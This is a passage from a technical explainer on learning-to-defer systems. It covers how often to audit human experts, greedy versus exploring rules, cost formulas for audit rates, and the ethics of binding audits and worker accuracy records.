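A designer can avoid this by giving every case a small minimum chance of audit and using an uncertainty-based method for the rest of the exploration. The random audits then provide evidence that does not depend on the assumed model, so they can reveal when the model is wrong.

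## When forced exploration is unnecessary

Random audits take up people's time, and binding audits also cause some wrong decisions. A system could avoid both problems if its ordinary work provided enough evidence about the people it is not consulting.

The most developed attempt comes from *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studies a system that predicts the next value in a series, such as the temperature in four hours. The system can use its own forecast for free or pay a fee for an expert's. The January version of the paper proposed a rule, inspired by information-directed sampling, that weighed each expert's predicted squared error plus fee against the information gained. The later version replaces this with a greedy rule that always picks the forecast with the lowest predicted squared error plus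 fee, but it does not compare the two rules directly.

### How one forecast updates beliefs about other experts

The method, L2D-SLDS, starts from an archive that contains every available expert's past forecasts and the true temperatures. From this it learns how the forecasts and the weather move together. In its simplest form, on a transformed temperature scale, the model is

latest temperature − next temperature = c₀g + noise

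expert k's forecast − latest temperature = cₖg + uₖ + noise.

Adding the two lines gives the expert's error. The *shared state* g affects the weather and all the forecasts, while the *private state* uₖ affects only expert k. How both states change over time depends on a hidden regime, which might correspond to settled or stormy weather.

The system observes the true temperature in every round, so it learns something about g even when it consults nobody. When it consults one expert, it also updates its beliefs about the others. Suppose the forecasts of experts A and B are equally uncertain and have a correlation of 0.6 once the temperature is known. If A's forecast is one degree warmer than expected, the system raises its expectation for B's forecast by 0.6 degrees. The variance of its belief about B falls by 36%, as in the squared-correlation formula for easy and hard cases.

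This also works for experts who are away. In one test on weather data from the German city of Jena, experts became unavailable and later returned. Over the first 20 rounds after each return, the average cost was 1.726 when the system had kept updating its estimates for the absent expert and 1.987 when it reset them to their starting values. Over the whole test, the difference was small (2.906 against 2.915).

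### What the guarantee requires

Montreuil and colleagues prove that the greedy rule's regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, without any exploration. One way to get this result is to learn enough from live observations. To choose well, the system has to estimate the differences in cost between its options, but it observes only the true temperature and the cost of the forecast it used. The proof therefore assumes that

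error in a cost difference ≤ Λ × error in predicting what the system observes + ξ.

Here Λ is a fixed number, and ξ covers everything about the experts that the observations do not reveal. If one of the system's candidate models is exactly right and ξ is zero, regret grows at most in proportion to √T, however often the best expert changes.

Λ depends on how clearly the outcome reveals the hidden state. If there are two hidden states and their average temperatures differ by a fraction ρ of the possible range, Λ is 2/ρ. It is 4 if the averages differ by half the range and 40 if they differ by 5% of it, and the main term of the regret bound is ten times as large in the second case.

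If the archive contains enough evidence to rule out inaccurate candidate models before deployment, regret can again be limited to about √T, even if live observations add nothing. But the remaining models must also describe the experts accurately during deployment, and longer runs require greater accuracy.

Regret is a weaker standard here than in the earlier bandit results, because it compares the system with an ideal decision-maker who has seen only what the system has seen. In the earlier sharp-or-tired example, that decision-maker would also keep every hard case and never find out that the reader is sharp. The greedy system therefore has no regret by this standard, although its regret by the earlier one averaged 250 wrong answers in 10,000 cases.

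### Greedy and exploring rules on weather data

Montreuil and colleagues tested whether exploration would have helped by keeping the forecasting model the same and trying two other rules for choosing. Inverse-gap weighting can pick any option that looks worse, with a probability that shrinks as the option's predicted disadvantage grows. Exponential weights with implicit exploration picks at random from a set of simple policies, favouring those that have done well.

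| Rule | Cost, Jena | Rounds with a consultation, Jena | Cost, Delhi | Rounds with a consultation, Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.502 | 100% | 0.954 | 2% |
| Inverse-gap weighting | 2.766 | 92% | 1.095 | 64% |
| Exponential weights | 3.071 | 99% | 0.981 | 7% |

The greedy rule had the lowest cost on both series and on a third from Melbourne. The Jena result provides little evidence about recovering from a mistaken decision to stop asking, because experts were free there and the greedy rule consulted one in every round. Inverse-gap weighting used the system's own forecast in 8% of rounds. That forecast had an average squared error of about 4.1, so if its errors in those rounds were average, they would account for about half of the difference in cost between the two rules.

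Delhi is more relevant because the fee was 0.22 and the greedy rule consulted an expert in only eight of 472 rounds. Inverse-gap weighting requested far more expert forecasts, and its predictions were no better. However, the system's own forecasts were almost as accurate as the experts', so the experts could add little.

All the experts in these tests were simple regression models with fixed coefficients. Their accuracy varied with the weather, but their underlying skill stayed the same. As the fee rose on the Jena data, the share of rounds with a consultation fell from 100% to zero. The greedy rule had the lowest cost at every fee except the highest, where it tied with the best alternatives. At that fee it no longer received any forecasts from the experts, which did no harm with fixed regression models.

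### Whether the outcome reveals a tired reader

The system can learn about the weather from the true temperature, and the weather affects which forecaster is better. A biopsy result gives it information about the patient, but doesn't by itself show whether the radiologist is tired, because cancer is equally likely either way. In the two-state example, this means that ρ is zero and no value of Λ is large enough.

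As long as the reader receives cases, their answers can reveal the change. Once the system stops deferring, it observes only the outcome and the model's errors, neither of which depends on the reader. The reader's condition is then part of ξ. In the trap described at the start, the estimate of the reader's accuracy stays at 80% even though the reader is back at 90%. If recovery after a bad week is normal, the estimated difference between reader and model is wrong by ten percentage points on every case. The regret bound then grows by ten wrong answers per 100 cases, so it no longer guarantees anything.

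A loss of skill is usually private in the same sense. The exception is when a whole team loses skill because the model has taken over the same kind of work from everyone, which makes one member's answers evidence about the others. The shared state can represent this, provided the system still consults someone on the team and has learned how strongly changes in the members' accuracy are correlated.

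That requires an archive in which several people answered the same cases. Double-reading programmes have one, but many organisations would have to create one, and Montreuil and colleagues do not include that expense in their costs. Records from before the model was introduced also cannot show how people lose skill afterwards.

Fatigue is more predictable because much of it depends on the time of day and the workload, which the system can observe without asking anyone.

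### Learning when people get worse

Mou and colleagues' method learns such a time pattern in advance. One version has a separate deferral score for each position in a sequence of 50 images. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one image to the next. This network also receives the latest available feedback on whether the person was right.

The main experiment uses simulated people whose accuracy follows the records of three CIFAR-10H workers. The first worker was nearly perfect for about 120 of 200 images and then became much less accurate. The second worker's accuracy collapsed briefly and recovered, and the third's declined in the second half of the session before partly recovering. The table shows the share of images that the person and the model together got right.

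| Deferral method | Late collapse | Brief collapse | Mild decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate score for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The recurrent network outperformed the method that ignores time by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. Without any feedback about the person, such as whether their recent answers were right, its performance dropped by at most 0.36 points. The drop was small because the network had already learned when accuracy would fall.

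This success depends on the pattern repeating. The simulated people followed the same accuracy curve in training and in the test, but each real worker completed only one session, so nobody knows whether the first worker's accuracy would collapse at the same point again. Mou and colleagues also replayed the workers' real answers and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last could be due to chance. They had calculated the accuracy curves from these same answers, so this test cannot show whether the pattern would hold on another day either.

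Training also required the person's answer to every image, including those that a working system would have left to the model. An organisation could collect these answers before it introduces deferral, or by deferring at random for a while, but either way it must collect them before training.

On chest X-rays and abusive tweets, the method also did better than the one that ignores time, but the drift in those tests was artificially strong. One simulated moderator's accuracy, for example, fell from 100% to 55% within ten tweets.

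### When people depart from the pattern

Feedback matters more when a person's accuracy changes unexpectedly. Mou and colleagues lowered the simulated person's accuracy by 15 percentage points for five images and then restored it. During the dip, feedback improved the recurrent network's results by 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three workers, compared with 0.37, 0.03 and 0.05 without a dip. Even so, the network lost most of its advantage over ignoring time for two of the workers. For the second, the advantage shrank from 2.15 points to 0.74.

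A dip that lasts only five images is too short for any method to react properly. Even if the person answers all five, a 15-point drop in accuracy adds only 0.75 errors on average. In the five images after the dip, the gains were back to normal.

A lasting change in accuracy is a harder test. In another experiment, the sequence continued for ten images beyond the 50 used in training, and the person's accuracy stayed above or below the final level of the learned curve. When the third worker's accuracy stayed ten points lower, the recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than the method that ignores time, despite the feedback. The version with separate scores kept using its last score and still did slightly better than the method that ignores time. Ten images is a very short period, and the experiments did not include anything like a gradual loss of skill over months.

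The timing of feedback may matter more than its quality. For the first worker, feedback was worth 0.36 points when it arrived at once and 0.15 when it arrived only every ten images. It was still worth 0.27 points when 30% of the results were recorded wrongly, and 0.25 when only a quarter were available. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. If they are real, a quick but imperfect reference answer could be more useful for tracking fatigue than a panel's verdict that arrives a week later.

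In all these tests, the system received feedback only on images it deferred. Mou and colleagues conclude that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when a person recovers, and they suggest deferring occasionally to gather feedback. Their method therefore reduces the need for exploration while people follow a known pattern, but does not eliminate it.

### When ordinary deferrals are varied enough

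A person who no longer receives one kind of case usually still receives others. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when a greedy system can learn enough from the choices it makes anyway. In the basic version, where all cases are alike, a problem is *self-identifiable* if knowing the exact average result of any inferior option is enough to prove it inferior. The greedy rule succeeds on such problems, with regret that grows only logarithmically. If a problem is not self-identifiable, there is some chance that the rule chooses an inferior option forever.

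Suppose the reader in the earlier example is sharp, so the model, with 85% accuracy on hard cases, is the worse option. Knowing the model's exact accuracy doesn't prove this, because the reader could instead be tired and get only 75% right. Slivkins and colleagues call this alternative a *decoy*, meaning a possible world in which the model is the better choice and performs exactly as it does now. A system that treats the reader as tired will keep giving hard cases to the model, and the model's results will never contradict that assumption.

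Another kind of case can remove the decoy. Suppose the reader also receives very hard cases, on which the model is right 60% of the time and the reader 85% if sharp and 70% if tired. The reader keeps these cases in either state because the model is less accurate on them. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection as before, about 50 answers on the very hard cases are enough to detect a recovery from 70% to 85%. The system can then return the hard cases to the reader without auditing any of them.

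This works only if the reader's accuracy on the two kinds of case rises and falls together. More generally, Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy rule can succeed if a simple formula links accuracy across all cases and the cases are diverse enough. The rule fails on almost all problems if the system assumes only that similar cases have similar results.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, give an exact condition for diversity when each option's expected result is a weighted sum of the case's features. Write X for the list of features. For every possible list of weights u, the smallest eigenvalue of

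E[XXᵀ × 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]

must be at least some fixed positive number. The weights u stand for the estimated difference between two options, and the term in curly brackets selects the cases on which the first option looks at least as good. The eigenvalue measures how much those cases vary in the direction in which they vary least. In other words, each option must remain the favourite on a varied set of cases, whatever the system currently believes. With two options, the greedy rule then learns as fast as the best exploring algorithms, apart from a constant factor.

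That condition excludes the trap by assumption. A formula for a reader's accuracy normally includes a constant, so that the reader can be better or worse on all cases at once. The constant acts as a feature with the value 1 in every case. If u is −1 for this feature and 0 for the others, Xᵀu is −1 for every case. The first option then looks worse on every case and is never chosen, so the eigenvalue is zero. This happens when a reader's estimated accuracy has fallen below the model's on every case.

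Greedy rules still often do well in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison on 524 datasets in which the greedy algorithm beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. They also propose an algorithm, Greedy-First, that starts without exploration, monitors its estimates, and begins to explore only if those for any option are improving too slowly. This happens when an option has received too few varied cases.

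A deferral system could use a similar check and start auditing a reader only when that reader's recent cases have become too few or too uniform. It would have to count only recent cases because people change, whereas Bastani and colleagues assume that the options never do.

### Rotas, overflow and outages

A person sometimes gets a case for reasons unrelated to the deferral rule, such as when the model is offline or readers have time for extra cases. The person's answers on these cases can replace audits if, among similar cases in the same period, whether a case reached the person is unrelated to how likely that person was to get it right.

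An outage comes closest to a random audit. If a model handles 10,000 cases a week around the clock, a two-hour outage sends people about 120 cases they would not normally see, more than half the 200 that a 2% audit would send them in a week. Once the model is back, the organisation can run it on the same cases to see which ones it would have kept and compare its answers with the people's.

But a team that normally receives 500 deferred cases a week now gets more than 120 in those two hours instead of about six, and rushed answers could make people look less accurate than they are. The evidence also comes only from whoever was on duty, so if outages happen mostly during maintenance at night, the team learns nothing about the day staff.

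Overflow produces the opposite bias. The algorithm by Saketos and colleagues defers more readily when the experts' queue is short, so the same borderline question may go to an expert in a quiet hour and stay with the model in a busy one. This yields human answers on both sides of the usual deferral boundary with little extra delay. However, these answers come from rested people and may overstate accuracy during busy periods. The variation is also limited to cases near the boundary, because even an idle team does not receive cases that the model handles confidently. When the queue is too long and the model takes over people's cases, the system gets less evidence about human accuracy.

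Shift rotas vary which person answers, but usually not whether a person answers. If two radiologists alternate on the same weekdays and the rota ignores the expected workload, they receive similar deferred cases, and a growing gap between their scores is good evidence that the accuracy of one of them has changed. If senior staff cover the difficult clinics, the comparison is unfair unless the analysis adjusts for the type of case. A rota also may not help correct an underestimate of one reader's accuracy. If the system keeps a separate estimate for each person, it defers more cases when a highly rated colleague is on duty, then goes back to keeping them when the underestimated reader returns, so it still collects few answers from that reader.

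The probability of these events is not known, so an analyst has to estimate how likely each case was to reach a person before weighting the results. An organisation can avoid this estimation by switching the model off for short periods chosen at random, much as the Polish clinics assigned AI-free examinations by date. This is forced exploration applied to blocks of time instead of single cases, and every answer in a block is a binding audit.

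## Setting the audit rate against its cost

An organisation that cannot learn enough about human accuracy from ordinary deferrals, rotas or outages has to decide how many audits to run. If it runs too few, cases go to the wrong decider because estimates are stale, and if it runs too many, people spend time on cases the model would have got right anyway. A simple mathematical model can weigh these two problems against each other, but it is new and unpublished, and nobody has tried it in a working system.

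### A formula for the number of audits

Suppose a reader's accuracy follows a random walk, changing each week by the same amount on all kinds of case, and that this weekly change is random with variance q. The system scores n audits a week. A single right-or-wrong answer from a reader with accuracy p has variance v = p(1 − p), so the average of a week's audits has variance v/n.

Let P be the average squared gap between the estimated and the true accuracy. Drift adds q to it every week. If the system combines old and new answers in the best way, a week's audits remove about P²n/v, provided that they are much less informative than the record so far. The estimate settles down when these amounts are equal:

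q = P²n/v, so P = √(qv/n).

When accuracy drifts, quadrupling the number of audits only halves P, because old answers become less informative about current accuracy. If accuracy never changed, the same increase would cut P to a quarter.

An error in the estimate of the reader's accuracy matters only for cases near the deferral boundary, where the reader and the model are about equally accurate. Let D be the number of weekly cases there per unit of difference in accuracy. If D = 20,000, the reader is up to one percentage point better than the model on 200 cases, one to two points better on another 200, and so on, and the model is better by the same margins on equally many cases. If the estimate is too low by e, the model handles D × e cases that should have gone to the reader. The reader's advantage on these cases ranges from zero to e and averages e/2, so the system loses De²/2 correct answers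 a week. It loses the same number if the estimate is too high by e. If each wrong answer costs L and the average of e² is P, misrouting costs an average of DLP/2 a week.

With a cost of k per audit, the weekly total is

kn + (DL/2) × √(qv/n),

which is smallest when

n = [D × L × √(qv) / (4k)]^(2/3).

At this point, misrouting costs exactly twice as much as the audits.

### A worked example

Take D = 20,000, a cost of €500 per wrong answer, a typical drift of one percentage point a week (q = 0.0001) and an accuracy of 90% (v = 0.09). Then √(qv) is 0.003.

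A parallel reading costs only the reader's time, say €10, and at that cost the best number of audits is 750^(2/3), or about 83 a week. In a binding audit, the reader's answer replaces the model's. If the model handled the case confidently, an answer with a 99.5% chance of being right is replaced by one with a 90% chance. This loses an average of 0.095 correct answers per audit, worth €47.50, which raises the cost of the audit to €57.50 and lowers the best number to 26 a week. A binding audit close to the boundary, where the model is only one percentage point more accurate than the reader, costs €15.

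| Kind of audit | Cost per audit | Best number a week | Typical error of the estimate | Total weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reading | €10 | 83 | 1.8 points | €2,480 |
| Binding, model 1 point better | €15 | 63 | 1.9 points | €2,830 |
| Binding, model 9.5 points better | €57.50 | 26 | 2.4 points | €4,440 |

If the model confidently handles 10,000 cases a week, 83 parallel readings give an audit rate of 0.8%, and 26 binding audits give a rate of 0.3%. With 100,000 such cases, 83 readings would give a rate below 0.1%.

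The exact number of parallel readings is not critical. Using half as many as the formula recommends would raise the total cost by 11%, and using twice as many would raise it by 14%. The 2% rate used in earlier examples, which gives 200 audits, would raise it by 24%.

### What changes the answer

Doubling the typical weekly drift from one point to two raises n by 59%, from 83 to 131. Doubling the number of cases near the boundary has the same effect. A higher cost per audit lowers n. If every parallel reading also needed a panel's verdict costing €100, n would be 17.

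Drift is the hardest of these quantities to measure. A random walk of one point a week typically moves accuracy by 3.6 points in a quarter and 7 in a year. Week-to-week comparisons are of little use for measuring it, because with 83 audits a week, chance alone typically produces differences of 4.7 points. Quarterly averages are more useful, because drift of this size would make consecutive quarters differ by about 2.9 points, compared with 1.3 from chance. A year contains only three such comparisons per reader, so an organisation would have to pool them across readers or start with a guess. Misjudging the drift by a factor of two raises the total cost by only 5% or 6%.

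Tracking people individually takes more audits. If ten readers share the work equally and their accuracies drift independently, each needs about 18 parallel readings a week, or 178 in total. The 83 are enough only if all ten drift together.

Scored answers from ordinary deferrals count towards n if they are as informative as audits. A team that gets 60 such answers a week needs only 23 audits. The team in the worked example might need none, because D = 20,000 implies 1,000 cases a week on which the reader is up to five points better than the model. If only a tenth of these eventually get a reference answer, the team has 100 scored answers. Audits are therefore mainly useful to organisations that rarely learn the correct answers to deferred cases, or whose deferred cases are too different from those near the boundary.

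Audits are also needed when the system stops deferring to someone. A practical rule is to count each person's scored answers every week and audit only enough cases to make up any shortfall. Under this rule, audits of the reader in the trap described at the start would begin as soon as the deferrals stopped.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula assumes that cases are spread evenly around the boundary, but in the scan example the reader was five points better than the model on every case. Underestimating the reader's accuracy therefore misroutes no cases until the error reaches five points, when it misroutes all 1,000. With a typical error of 1.8 points, the estimate would be at least five points too low only about 0.3% of the time.

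A random walk can also drift without limit, whereas a reader who has a bad month probably returns to roughly their usual accuracy. Suppose accuracy still moves by about a point a week but tends to return to its long-run average, typically staying within two points of it. Then a system that knows this average and never audits has a typical error of only two points, which costs €2,000 a week. The best number of parallel readings falls from 83 to about 32. Binding audits at €57.50 are not worthwhile, because even the first one each week saves only about €36.

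The model also doesn't fit within-day changes, such as the late-morning dip in specificity that Alshabibi and colleagues measured. A weekly average hides these changes, so the system has to estimate them separately by time of day. After a sudden and lasting drop, the typical error is a poor guide to how long the estimate stays wrong. At 83 audits a week, the test described earlier takes about three weeks to detect a fall from 90% to 85%.

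The square-root formula for P itself is accurate when n is far below v/q (900 in the example). At 83 audits a week, it is within about 1% of the exact average. The formula uses a constant cost k, but k is higher when the reader's queue is long because each audit then delays more cases, as in the queueing model of Saketos and colleagues.

### Paying for evidence when accuracy is fixed

The power of two thirds also appears in research on costly feedback. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023), study a learner that incurs a cost c each time it observes an action's reward. If the average loss per decision falls as K/√n after n observations, the total cost of T decisions is cn + TK/√n, which is smallest at n = (TK/2c)^(2/3). They prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

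In their formula, n is the total for the whole run. The learner collects all its feedback at the start and then stops, which makes sense only if the options never change.

They also calculate that two options can be too similar to be worth telling apart when the difference between them is below the cube root of 8c ln(2T/δ)/T. Here c is the cost of feedback as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer, T is the number of cases, and δ is the accepted risk of a mistake. If c is one fiftieth, as it is for the parallel readings, then with 100,000 cases and a 5% risk the limit is about 2.9 percentage points.

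Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, derives the best rule for the lending problem described earlier, in which granting a loan corresponds to giving the reader a case. The rule is a threshold that becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, so a reader with a poor record stops getting cases only once that record is long enough.

Suppose the model is right 85% of the time, a reader has got four out of five cases right, and about 1,000 future cases matter. Trying the reader on another case, and on a second if the first goes well, loses an average of 0.06 correct answers. There is a two-thirds chance that the reader gets both right, which would raise the estimate of the reader's accuracy to six out of seven, or 85.7%. Giving the reader the remaining cases would then gain about seven correct answers, so the trial is worthwhile. If the reader has instead got 400 out of 500 right,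 even learning their exact accuracy would gain only about 0.01 correct answers on average. Trying the reader on one more case would lose 0.05, so the system stops deferring.

It never starts again, because the record stays the same. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, proves that stopping permanently is optimal when later rewards count for less than earlier ones. If only the average reward over an unlimited future matters, the best rule always gives the next case some chance of acceptance, because any finite loss from learning becomes negligible. Both results assume a fixed success rate. If accuracy drifts, the 400 out of 500 gradually become irrelevant, and a permanent stop is a mistake even when later cases count for less.

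### Exploration that never ends

Slivkins and Upfal, in *Adapting to a Changing Environment* (2008), study the opposite situation, in which the average reward of every option follows a random walk between fixed limits, so the learner must never stop exploring. If the learner sees only the reward, such as whether an answer was right, their algorithm keeps the average loss per round roughly proportional to σ, the typical change in an option's average reward per round. If each try revealed the option's exact average, the loss would be roughly proportional to σ².

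In the audit formula, the total cost is proportional to the drift to the power of two thirds, so if drift falls to a tenth of its former level, the cost falls only to 22%. In the two results by Slivkins and Upfal, the cost would fall to a tenth and a hundredth. Their learner loses only the difference in reward when it tries an option, whereas an audit has a fixed price.

Their algorithm for exact observations also suggests how to divide audits between people. It tries an option again once drift could have closed the last known gap. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the waiting time is (gap/σ)². With a drift σ of one point a week, a reader two points behind the model would be due for a check after four weeks, and one five points behind after 25 weeks. Each check would have to be a batch of audits, because a single answer is weak evidence of accuracy.

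### Fixed budgets and queues

Many organisations have a fixed number of staff hours instead of a price per audit. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) gives the system a total budget B for T cases. The system asks a person only if the predicted gain exceeds the predicted human time multiplied by a price. The price rises after the system uses more than its average allowance of B/T and falls after it uses less. Both predictions are optimistic, as in confidence-bound methods.

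Reid and colleagues tested the algorithm on puzzles that 396 people had solved, which involved packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. A simple computer program did about as well as the people on average but succeeded on different puzzles, and the two combined did better than either alone. With a smaller budget, the algorithm could not explore people's work as thoroughly, so its results fell much further behind the best possible ones. Reid and colleagues conclude that information costs much more when the budget is small. Similarly, in the audit formula, a limit of 40 parallel readings a week has the same effect as raising the price of each from €10 to about €30.

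Another test used almost 29,000 answers from 145 people who classified distorted photographs. With the weaker of two AI models and a tight budget, the algorithm did much worse than the best possible policy. Some people took far longer than others, and the algorithm could not predict how long they would take. An organisation that sets k from an average reading time could face the same problem.

The guarantee requires a budget of more than about √d × T^(3/4), where d is the number of features describing a case. It also assumes that a fixed formula links these features to human performance. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* criticises this assumption as often too restrictive. Reid and colleagues leave continuous adaptation to change for future work.

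When reviewers are busy, the main drawback of a review may be delay. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a platform where posts wait in a queue for human reviewers. The paper's basic rule sends a post for review if the expected harm from leaving it to the AI outweighs the extra congestion. The platform doesn't know in advance how harmful each type of post is, so it must learn this from the reviews.

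Optimistic estimates alone can leave a type of content unreviewed. In one example, text posts are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, while 95% of videos are harmful. Text posts stay online 96 times as long, so reviewing them prevents more harm per post, and their queue is always longer. The reviewers therefore never reach a video, and without data on videos, the system leaves them all online.

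Lykouris and Weng use a separate queue for posts that the system needs to learn from. The queue holds at most one post at a time, and reviewers take that post first. The system adds a post only if it is still unsure whether posts of that type are harmful on average. They argue against reserving a fixed part of the reviewers' time for labelling, because that wastes capacity when the number of posts fluctuates.

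This is a reasonable objection to a constant audit rate. A deferral system could likewise keep one audit queued for each person whose accuracy has become too uncertain. However, the need for extra labels would keep returning for human accuracy. It eventually disappears in Lykouris and Weng's setting because they assume that reviewers are always right and that each type of post has a fixed distribution of harm.

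### Capping the loss from exploration

A manager may accept audits only if they can never make results much worse than the usual method would. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) requires the total reward to stay, at all times, above a fraction 1 − α of what the usual method would have earned. Each use of the usual method widens the margin above this minimum, which leaves room for exploration that may earn less.

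Suppose the usual method is the model with 99.5% accuracy, and α is 1%. Each case that the model decides adds about 0.01 correct answers to the reserve, and a binding audit by a reader with 90% accuracy uses up 0.085. The system can make one audit for every eight or nine cases that the model decides. Audits are less frequent at first because the algorithm by Wu and colleagues uses the lowest plausible accuracy for the reader. That is zero for an unknown reader, so the first audit has to wait until the model has decided 99 cases.

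A 1% limit would let the error rate triple, from 0.5% to 1.5%. The 26 binding audits in the worked example lower accuracy on 10,000 cases by only 0.025 percentage points, a fortieth of what the limit allows. For a very accurate model, a cap on extra errors is therefore more useful than a limit based on the share of correct answers.

Later versions change what the cap applies to. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends it to options whose value depends on the features of each case. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the rewards actually received instead of their expected values, with health care and investment as examples. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) allows an expected total loss, relative to the usual method, that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Unlike parallel readings, a constant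 rate of binding audits on confidently handled cases would eventually exceed such a limit unless better deferral made up for the roughly 2.4 errors the audits add every week.

### Rare errors with very large costs

These caps all limit a total, so many small gains can offset one disaster. The audit formula has the same weakness because it uses a single cost for every error. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) notes that costs can differ between types of error and even between cases. In medicine, for example, people generally consider a false alarm less harmful than a missed disease.

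An average cost of €500 per error could mean that 99 errors cost €100 each and one costs €40,100. At 26 a week, binding audits would cause about 127 extra errors a year, including one or two of the expensive ones. A hospital might refuse to cause even one such error deliberately, whatever it saves elsewhere.

Stale estimates cause serious errors too. Even with these 26 audits, misrouting leads to about six wrong answers a week, and without them it would lead to more. That is a good reason to audit, but it doesn't justify letting the less accurate answer decide, because a parallel reading provides the same evidence.

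Parallel readings could improve decisions slightly. If the model and the reader err independently, they disagree on about 10% of the audited cases. Paying a second person €10 to settle each disagreement adds about €1 to the average cost of an audit. If that person is always right, correcting the model's errors in these cases saves about €2.25 per audit.

A hospital could therefore ban binding audits wherever an error might be irreversible and use parallel readings instead. Leaving those cases out of the audits altogether would be worse, because nobody would know how accurate people are on the cases where errors matter most.

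### The person whose case is used

In a binding audit of a confidently handled case, the patient or applicant bears a risk so that the system can make better decisions for others. The individual risk is small, since 26 audits among 10,000 cases add about one chance in 4,000 that any given person receives a wrong decision.

A lottery puts people with easy cases at risk to improve deferral for people with cases near the boundary. Its defenders can argue that everyone takes the same small risk and benefits from better deferral, but this is only partly true. The argument is fairly convincing for patients, because someone with a routine scan this year may have a doubtful one later. It is weaker in lending or bail, where the same people may always have easy cases. If one social group has most of the confidently handled cases, it also bears most of the extra errors.

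Even a decision that seems to favour someone may harm them. If a bank grants a loan to learn whether the borrower can repay it, the borrower may default, and Wei notes that this can damage their creditworthiness. The total harm from the experiment therefore includes this damage as well as the bank's own loss.

Medical researchers may normally assign treatments at random only if experts are uncertain which is better. Binding audits of cases near the deferral boundary can meet this standard, but binding audits of cases the model handles confidently cannot, since the system leaves those cases to the model because the model seems clearly better.

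Asking patients for consent would answer part of the objection, but it can bias the estimate. Suppose 20% of patients opt out of audits, and readers are right on 85% of those patients' scans and 91.25% of the rest. The true accuracy is 90%, but the audits will show 91.25%, however many the hospital carries out. A hospital could avoid this bias by letting patients opt out of binding audits only and using parallel readings for those who do. A parallel reading is similar to an ordinary quality check, but another person still sees the patient's records, so patients should know that it may happen.

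### Accuracy records and the people they describe

Audits also produce a record of each worker's mistakes. A manager could use it to set pay, order retraining or dismiss people, although the system collected the data only to divide up cases.

Audit scores are usually too weak as evidence for decisions such as compulsory retraining. With 18 audits a week, a reader has 72 scored answers after four weeks, and the measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If readers' true accuracies typically differ from the average by three points, the scores have a reliability of only about 0.42. A reliability of 0.8 is advisable for such decisions, but reaching it takes about 400 answers, or 22 weeks, by which time the reader's accuracy may have changed. Errors in deferral are easier to reverse, because the system can return cases to a reader when the estimate improves.

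Using the scores for discipline can also make them less accurate, because it gives people a stronger reason to take extra care with cases that look like audits, or to ask colleagues for help with them. Discipline may be unfair, too, if a reader has lost skill because the model took over the cases that used to provide practice.

Hiding all individual results from managers would also be a poor solution, because patients could be harmed if nobody notices a dangerously inaccurate reader. A reasonable compromise is to treat a low audit score as a reason for a larger, separate test, not as proof of poor work. The organisation would have to tell workers about this in advance and let them see and challenge the reference answers behind their scores.

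Even if no manager is involved, a worker paid per case loses income when the system stops deferring to them, perhaps because of one unlucky week. Audits give such workers a chance to be assigned cases again, provided that the organisation pays for parallel readings at the normal rate.
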